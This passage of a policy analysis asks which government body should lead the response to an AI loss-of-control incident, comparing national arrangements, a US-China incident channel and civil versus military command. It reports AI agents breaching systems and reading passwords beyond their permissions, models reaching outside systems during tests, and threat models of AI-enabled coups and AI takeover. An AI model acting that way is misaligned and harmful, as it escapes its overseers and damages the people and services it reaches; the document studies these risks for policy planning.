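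China's expertise in AI safety is scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over all the ministries concerned. China's AI safety association, often compared to the British institute, is a network of research bodies. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. The paper covers policy and diplomacy, so it does not prove that an emergency response would fail, but it does suggest that the CAC would have to gather its experts from several institutions after an incident had begun.

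Public documents are less clear about the roles of the security ministries and the army. The plan describes the army's specialist units as a shock force for rescue work, and older rules let a local government ask nearby troops directly for help when the danger is urgent. The army has had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024, but these documents don't show whether it would act against an AI agent inside China.

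China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, may suspect a foreign attack early in an incident. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. If a US company's AI agent were found on Chinese servers, the ministry might suspect an American operation, as players in RAND's exercises suspected China.

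### The European Union: models in Brussels, police at home

No EU institution commands police or soldiers, but the Commission has power over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from a developer and test its model. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

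These are a regulator's powers and would work slowly in an emergency. Taking a model off the market prevents new customers from using it but doesn't remove copies from hacked servers. The AI Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a developer could argue that much of the Act did not apply to a test like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The EU's code of practice for these models lists loss of control as one of four serious risks. Zhang and colleagues note that developers following the code commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the Commission should at least hear about some incidents quickly. But the code is a set of rules for companies, and Europe has not named loss of control in an emergency plan.

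If the water utility were in Lyon, the French national cyber agency, ANSSI, would help it. ANSSI works under the prime minister and is not part of an intelligence service. Police and prosecutors would look for evidence. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, would organise relief and could formally request troops. French law forbids the armed forces to act at home for civil purposes without such a request.

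Other member states divide the work differently. Germany's cyber agency belongs to the interior ministry, and its constitution restricts the army's use at home more tightly because of the country's history. Soldiers may help in a natural disaster or an especially serious accident, and a town without water might count as such an accident.

Under EU cybersecurity law, national authorities can give essential companies binding instructions, but a cloud company is normally supervised by the country where it has its main European base, which for several American firms is Ireland. A French official who wanted such a company to change how it ran its service might have to ask the Irish authority, though French police could still seize a server in France with the proper legal order.

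The EU has networks that connect its members' cyber agencies and crisis managers. Its treaties also commit members to help one another after a terrorist attack or disaster, with troops if necessary, when the affected country asks. These arrangements help members coordinate, but each government still decides what its own forces do. Shamir and colleagues' exercises suggest that even a single European cabinet could take some time to decide whether it was facing a crisis.

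### Japan puts the roles into law

Japan has spelled out more fully than most democracies when police and soldiers may enter an attacker's computers. Its parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence in May 2025, and the powers take effect in stages up to 2027.

The laws let the government look for servers that attackers are using by analysing some technical data, such as internet addresses and commands, but only from communications that cross Japan's borders. Specially appointed police officers may then enter such a server and disable it if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to do the same alongside the police, but only against an especially organised and planned attack from abroad on important systems. An independent commission must normally approve each operation, but in an emergency officials may act first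 and tell the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, officials must also consult the foreign minister.

The police and the military therefore have separate legal tests. This is much clearer than in the US, where lawyers would have to work out during an incident how the Posse Comitatus Act and several cyber laws interact.

However, Japan's laws are still about attacks. An AI agent that nobody instructed could easily meet the police test of urgent danger, but it seems unlikely to meet the military test of an organised and planned attack from abroad. The police would probably have to act alone in a control incident, even if the armed forces had better engineers. Lawmakers may have wanted this, because Japan has closely restricted its military since the Second World War.

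### The four systems compared

| | Britain | Australia | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Lead department; COBR in a large emergency | Lead minister; cyber coordinator brings the agencies together | Province or national command; CAC coordinates cyber incidents | Each member state; the Commission for AI models |
| Where the expertise is | NCSC in GCHQ; AI Security Institute | Signals Directorate; new AI safety institute | CAC's technical teams and several research institutes | National cyber agencies; the Commission's AI Office |
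| When troops may help | Civil request and a minister's approval | State request; a formal call-out for violent disorder | Government request, under military command | Each country's own law |
| Who can order a company to stop | Ministers, mainly through untested emergency regulations | Home Affairs, with the minister's authorisation, for critical infrastructure | Governments at several levels | National authorities for services; the Commission for models |
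| Are AI incidents named? | As a chronic risk, not an emergency | Apparently not in the crisis framework | On the monitoring list, not as a class of emergency | In rules for developers |

Britain and Australia show that a signals intelligence agency can run the technical response while civil ministers stay in charge. Both countries leave criminal investigation to the police. But neither has publicly tested its arrangements on a control incident.

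### When an incident crosses a border

Police in friendly countries already have a way to ask each other for help with the foreign servers in the water utility example. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, must keep a contact point open day and night to help preserve evidence and trace suspects. The United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and most EU members belong to it, but China does not. The contact points are also meant for investigating crimes, and a control incident may not be a crime.

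The United States and China have begun to set up their own arrangement for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

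### Who would answer the call?

Neither government appears to have said publicly who will operate its end of the channel. Arab48 (2026) reported that the White House document did not name the agencies, explain how the channel would work or list the incidents that would trigger its use.

Bessent was due to lead the American side of the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Society says that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which Bessent runs, but that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and his staff is small. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng also handles trade with the United States. Both men can reach their presidents, which would matter in a crisis. But each side also needs someone available at any hour who can understand an agent's logs, and neither man's office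 is an obvious place to find that person.

The US and China had a similar problem in earlier talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society thinks the American team lacked technical capacity too. The talks did not continue under the next US president.

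NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, would be a sensible American technical contact, though it has no power to give orders. In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) already coordinates cyber emergencies and works with the national computer emergency team. The NSA may know more about an attack than either body, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust what it told them.

### What should trigger a warning?

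Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before the United States or China warns the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects both governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

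The difference would matter in the water utility example if one of the three foreign countries were China. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would warn Beijing as soon as it found the agent on a hacked Chinese server. Under Chan's, Washington might not, because the only serious harm was in the United States. Triolo's lower threshold is better for containment, since the servers in China could be spreading the agent back to America. But it would also produce many more calls, and Beijing would learn something about the weaknesses of American models from each one. A reasonable compromise would be a brief technical notice for minor cases and a call between senior officials for serious ones.

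A government can share information about an AI incident only if it has that information. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with a perfect hotline, Washington could not have told Beijing that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI had traced it to them.

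A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The United States and Russia had made a more practical arrangement in 2013, when they agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through centres they already staffed around the clock for nuclear notifications. Receiving messages was the staff's job, so they did not have to decide whether to take a call from an opponent.

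### Progress since September

By 10 November the United States and China were still setting up their direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries had begun the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account of his speech.

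Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should not make major military decisions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That could prevent some incidents, but it doesn't settle who would respond to one.

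Meanwhile, the dispute over technology is getting worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese official who received a warning about an American AI agent would have to decide whether it was an honest request to shut down some servers or another attempt to limit China's computing power. The two presidents' next chance to settle who runs the channel is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

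## Should a military, intelligence or civil authority lead?

A civil authority should normally lead the response to an AI incident, while the armed forces and intelligence services direct only their own operations. Most of the work happens on privately owned computers inside the country, where those services have little power, and on the first day nobody may know whether there is an enemy. However, existing civil bodies are weak, and the case for military or intelligence leadership is much stronger when an AI agent is running in a hostile country or a foreign state is directing it.

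### The case for military or intelligence leadership

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- An AI agent can copy itself and do damage faster than civil agencies usually make decisions.
- The armed forces and intelligence services have unique means, such as disabling a server in a hostile country or intercepting a foreign government's messages.
- A foreign state may be behind the incident.
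- Therefore, these services should direct the national response.

An AI agent can move fast. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's passwords and keys before staff acted on an alert. The speed of a response depends mostly on whether somebody has approved it in advance. CISA, a civil agency, can issue emergency directives that make federal civilian agencies act within hours or days. In 2024, for example, it ordered agencies to disconnect a flawed program for remote access to networks within two days (CNAS, 2025). On 11 September 2001, by contrast, the military's order to shoot down hijacked aircraft never reached the pilots.

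The armed forces have operations centres staffed through the night and people who are used to obeying orders at once. CISA could get some of this advantage by borrowing military staff or giving its own duty officers more authority in advance. Neither CISA nor the armed forces could make a private company act faster if it was free to refuse.

The claim about unique means is true mainly abroad. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, by RAND researchers Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), points out that private firms do most of the work on advanced AI and that its effects fall largely outside direct state control. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack without needing a military unit. According to War on the Rocks, its responders used AI to do in hours what usually takes days. Other victims were less capable. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached outside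 systems during tests. In two of them, the affected organisations had not detected it and needed a warning, which Anthropic had the information to give.

The possibility of a foreign attacker is harder to dismiss. If a hostile state has disabled a water system, a slow response could encourage it to disable more. No foreign state is known to be behind any of the four 2026 cases compared earlier, though that sample is small and may omit incidents that intelligence services handled secretly. CNAS adds that it may be unclear whether AI was involved in an incident. Uncertainty about the attacker and the cause is a good reason to have NSA analysts investigating from the first hour, but they can do that without directing everybody else.

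### From means to command

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if whoever has the most important means should be in charge. By that principle, the developer, which can read the agent's logs and stop many of the copies, would often have the best claim to lead in a control incident, but few people would have wanted OpenAI to direct the FBI in July 2026.

The leader of a national response has to decide between conflicting interests. In the water utility example, one hacked server may hold the best evidence of what the agent did, and another may run a hospital's appointment system. The leader has to decide whether to disconnect each server and answer for the result, and skill at attacking foreign computers is little help with those decisions.

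A narrower and much better version of the argument is that the body that has to act should already be in charge when a handover would take too long. This justifies military command of an operation against a server in a hostile country, once the president or the defense secretary has approved it, but not of the search for hacked servers in Ohio.

### Objections to a military or intelligence lead

The worst danger is that a government will misjudge the cause of an incident and escalate. In RAND's exercise, players wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible but cooperate with it if an AI was out of control. Putting a general in charge could make escalation more likely, even if a general is no more likely than a civilian to misjudge the cause. The general would have military options ready, and Beijing might take the appointment as a sign that Washington believed it was under attack.

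Supporters of military leadership can reply that only the president could order a serious escalation, and that officers are often more cautious than the politicians above them. Solar Sunrise gives them some support, because the Pentagon suspected Iraq but did not retaliate before the FBI found the teenage hackers. The case equally supports leaving the search for the culprit to civil investigators.

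Secrecy could also stop other companies from learning what the agent did in a control incident, which they need to know because their own models might do the same. Policymakers and researchers already often learn of serious incidents only when a company volunteers the information, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). Companies are under less pressure to disclose an incident that harmed nobody outside the company, so a classified response could hide the cases that would serve as early warnings.

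Security measures can also hinder defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face's investigators ran into those limits in July. More than 40 companies and other organisations later joined an alliance launched by Nvidia to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort.

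Some secrecy would remain under a civil lead. Federal law protects much of what companies tell the Department of Homeland Security from public records requests and from use in lawsuits, and companies might say less without that protection. But the normal job of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, is to warn the owners of vulnerable machines, while an intelligence service must first consider whether a warning would reveal its sources.

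**Most AI expertise is in companies.** This weakens the case for any government body to lead, and CNAS says the government is still catching up. It weakens the military's case in particular only if engineers would be less willing to work with the military. Some were unwilling in peacetime: in 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, and Google did not renew it. In an emergency, most engineers would probably help whoever asked. The companies would also lead poorly, because they lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to put the national interest first.

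Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. According to CNAS, a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president use more than 130 other legal powers, and presidents have used the act 71 times. The first emergency declared under it began during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

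An AI emergency would be especially easy to prolong, because it may be impossible to prove that the last copy of an agent is gone. But the president would have emergency powers whichever agency led the response, so a civil lead is not a safeguard by itself. Fixed expiry dates on those powers, like the 30-day limit on Britain's emergency regulations, would be a stronger safeguard.

### AI-enabled seizures of power

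*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one person or a small group in control of sufficiently capable AI could take over a country without much support. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or ignore an order. AI systems could replace many of these people, and they would refuse only if somebody had built them to.

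The paper identifies three ways this could happen:

- The head of a government, army or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to him or her alone.
- Somebody secretly builds a loyalty into AI systems that many institutions, including the armed forces, later use.
- A few people gain exclusive access to the most capable AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning.

Their argument is about coups in general, but it also applies to incident command. A general hunting for copies of a rogue agent might ask the developer for its most capable model with the safeguards removed, forbid other bodies to use it, take control of networks and classify the records. Each step could make sense in an emergency, but together they would leave one person with troops, exclusive access to powerful AI and a reason to keep everyone else from seeing what was happening.

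The argument depends on AI being able to replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, but armed forces still need people for most of their work. It also applies to civilians, since a president could use a civil agency to gain the same control and a company's chief executive might not need a government post. The danger is greatest when one leader has both AI and troops, so a general would need more checks than the head of CISA.

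Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to share access to the strongest models. During an incident, this could mean requiring two departments to approve any use of a model without its safeguards, and sending the logs to Congress.

These checks take time, and too many could prevent officials from stopping an AI that was escaping control. However, one commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, checks on the leader would also help guard against an AI takeover.

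### Weaknesses of a civil lead

CISA is short of staff, and CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, is tiny. According to CNAS, CAISI has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. In its 2025 report, CNAS proposed a CAISI budget of $59.2 million, enough for 100 people, including ten cyber experts and ten people to work with companies and other agencies. More than half of the posts would be for researchers and testers, rather than for people to clean up servers.

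Civil decisions are also slow when several agencies have to agree. Congress can move faster than people expect. The CARES Act, the economic relief law of March 2020, took slightly over a week from first negotiations to the president's signature. That is still far too long if an agent is copying itself, so the leader needs the powers beforehand. A military chain of command is faster, but only inside the Department of Defense, so a general leading the national response would still have to persuade the utility and the governors.

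Civil leaders have weaker access to secret intelligence. An EPA official who understands the water system may lack the clearance to read an NSA report about who attacked it. This is fairly easy to fix, since the FBI already handles secret intelligence and the NSA supported the civil agencies during the SolarWinds response. A civil leader would need NSA officers in the same room and a quick way to turn their findings into unclassified instructions for server owners.

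Civil agencies' closeness to the companies may be the hardest problem. CAISI has a reason not to offend developers, because it depends on their cooperation for much of its access to models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington within days of the disclosure, pushing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack. Lawfare objected that OpenAI's disclosure also served as an advertisement. The disclosure presented the escape as evidence of the models' capabilities, and Hugging Face joined a programme that gave it access to OpenAI's defensive tools.

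A leader who relied on that account might miss a simpler explanation, such as a badly built test environment. But military leadership would not avoid this problem, because the Pentagon buys models from the same companies and is under orders to spread them widely. It would also have a conflict of interest if the dangerous agent were a military one.

CNAS proposes an AI Security Review Board to investigate incidents afterwards, with full-time members and the power to subpoena information from companies. It would improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden established by executive order in 2021. After Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud service in 2023, that board publicly called the company's security culture "inadequate". But it completed only three major investigations and could not compel companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members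 in early 2025. The Microsoft investigation took nearly a year, so a review board could hold companies to account but could not help on the first day of an incident.

### Whom do the published proposals put in charge?

None of the main proposals puts the armed forces or an intelligence service in charge of the response, and most name no leader. This is weak evidence for a civil lead, because the proposals come from think tanks and AI researchers rather than people who have commanded a response.

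*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for an AI Emergency Response Unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. These powers do not include command of the response, and the recommendation does not place the unit in any department. The paper also proposed a hotline staffed by experts on AI and national security. In one of its scenarios, worried employees at an AI company could warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

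In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Ortega of Apollo Research proposes giving the government more power. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" explaining why the model did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. The agency could then investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security.

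This definition of an incident is useful because it includes near misses. A developer that had claimed its model could not help an amateur break into a power company would have to report evidence that it could, even if nobody had tried. But the scheme covers only models released to the public, so it could have missed the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. The duty to notify also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which might not happen on the first day in the water utility example.

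Ortega's outline refers only to "a government agency", but the bodies he takes as models are all civil, including the nuclear power regulator and the board that investigates air accidents. The air accident board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while Ortega's agency would contain the emergency, investigate it and order changes. An agency with all three powers might be reluctant to find fault with its own response.

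The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, stresses that a duty to report incidents does not provide a plan for responding to them. California, New York and the EU require reports of AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the group has called for a national database of AI incidents. The Future Society (2026) describes expert discussions it has held on "red lines" for AI and on the institutions needed for serious incidents. A database would help officials recognise a pattern of incidents, but somebody else would have to respond.

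The table also covers the proposals that earlier sections introduced.

| Proposal | Who would lead a response | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A new unit would coordinate; no department named | Triggers, drills, a hotline, auditors inside companies |
| Ortega | An unnamed government agency would coordinate containment | Notice within 24 hours; power to require fixes |
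| Somani and colleagues | RAND's summary names no lead and divides tasks among developers, testing institutes and departments | Shared detection criteria; escalation protocols |
| CNAS | CAISI would lead on AI risks across government; no incident commander | Working group under the White House science office and National Security Council; exercises; a review board |
| Stix and colleagues | The executive summary names nobody | Emergency plans that are easy to put into effect |
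| The Future Society | Its account of the problem names nobody | Tests of how existing AI laws would work in a crisis |

CNAS comes closest to choosing a leader, but for AI risks in general, which involves knowing which models are dangerous and advising other agencies. CAISI could become good at that work without being ready to lead a response, which requires deciding at any hour which servers to disconnect.

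### Four arrangements in the water utility example

The proposals and existing plans suggest four arrangements. On day one, nobody knows why the utility has lost its control system. Suppose that by day seven investigators have found either that the agent acted without instructions or that a foreign state directed it.

| Arrangement | Day one, cause unknown | Day seven, nobody instructed the agent | Day seven, a foreign state did |
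|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence lead | Quick search for a foreign attacker; slower public warnings | Leader has little special knowledge of the remaining work | Strong on the attacker; civil agencies still restore services |
| Dedicated AI emergency body | Strong if somebody recognises the agent; otherwise nobody may call it | Best understanding of the agent | Supports security agencies and the clean-up |
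| Civil lead with military support | Work starts at once, with few staff | Same leader continues | Same leader handles the clean-up; military acts abroad |
| Joint task force with fixed handovers | Civil head leads; military and intelligence officers prepare | FBI hands over the work of stopping the agent | Military takes over operations abroad only |

An intelligence lead would be most useful if the NSA already had evidence of a foreign attack. Without that evidence, the leader might want to keep watching the agent while the utility and the governors wanted it stopped. If the agent turned out to have acted alone, the lead would have to pass to someone else mid-response or stay with a service that had no special knowledge of the remaining work. Britain and Australia largely avoid this by having a signals intelligence agency do the technical work under civil ministers. Clayton's appointment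 is different because he coordinates policy without running a technical response.

A dedicated AI emergency body would understand the agent better than any other agency and might already know the developer's engineers. But on day one the utility's staff would see only dead screens and would probably call the FBI or CISA, so the AI body might not hear about the case until somebody had recognised the agent. By day seven it would be well placed to lead if nobody had instructed the agent, although it would still need CISA to reach the owners of the hacked servers.

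A specialist body could also decline between emergencies. Wasil and colleagues cite the White House's pandemic office as an example of how the government prepares for sudden threats. Congress created that office after Covid-19, but by mid-2025 it reportedly had almost no staff. A small AI unit inside CISA could work on ordinary cyber incidents between AI emergencies, and CISA would be more likely to notice if the unit stopped working.

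With **a civil lead**, the government could start responding before it knew the cause. A senior CISA official could ask cloud companies to disconnect the rented servers and warn other water utilities, while the NSA looked for a foreign attacker and the National Guard brought water. The FBI would keep control of its criminal investigation, because nobody outside law enforcement should decide whom to charge. This is close to the existing US plan, except that one official would settle disputes about the overall response.

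The same official could stay in charge on day seven whatever the cause. If a foreign state was responsible, the president would decide how to respond to it, while the civil leader continued to restore the utility and clean the servers. The main weakness would be that CISA has too few people for an incident of this size and could not order a private company to disconnect anything. The president could settle who leads the federal agencies, but Congress would probably have to grant clear power over companies.

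A joint task force would keep a civil authority in the lead but decide in advance when to hand over particular jobs. Chatham House, the London think tank, warns that improvising the whole response would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends preparing arrangements for particular situations beforehand. The task force might have a civil head, a military deputy, and members from the FBI, CISA, the NSA and CAISI. The developer's engineers could join as advisers, without a vote on decisions about their company.

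The thresholds are difficult to set. The Institute for Security and Technology puts an AI at level 4 of its five warning levels when incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm, three or more warning signs appear in a single case, and there is evidence that the AI is hiding what it does. Level 4 could be a sensible point to convene the task force. But an AI can reach that level without any foreign involvement, so reaching it would be a poor reason to put a general in charge.

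Stix and colleagues distinguish a Deviation from a Bounded Loss of Control partly by economic damage, using the amount at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale. This threshold helps with planning and with comparing incidents afterwards, but nobody would know the amount of damage on the first day.

Thresholds for a handover should instead depend on facts that officials can check quickly, and each should cover one job. For example:

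- **Operations abroad.** The military takes over for a particular server if the host country refuses to help or cannot act in time, and the president has approved.
- **Attribution.** The intelligence services take the lead in tracing the attacker if the FBI and the NSA both find evidence of foreign direction.
- **Stopping the agent.** The FBI hands this job to CISA, with CAISI and the developer advising, once the logs show that nobody instructed the agent.
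- **Expiry.** Any handover to the military or the intelligence services ends after seven days unless the president renews it and tells Congress why.

On day one of the water utility example, none of these conditions would be met, so the civil head would lead and the others would prepare. If one of the three foreign countries refused to act on its servers, the military could take over that job without taking over the response in Ohio. On day seven, the third rule would provide the step missing from the existing plan for incidents with no attacker.

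Requiring two agencies to agree on attribution would reduce the risk of escalating over one agency's mistake, but it could also delay the response to a real attack. The president could overrule the agencies, but should have to record the reason. The wording of each rule matters just as much. If a rule allowed Cyber Command to act "in coordination with" the civil head, the two could repeat the argument that closed El Paso's airspace. If it instead required "the written approval of the civil head or the president", officers would at least know whose signature they needed.
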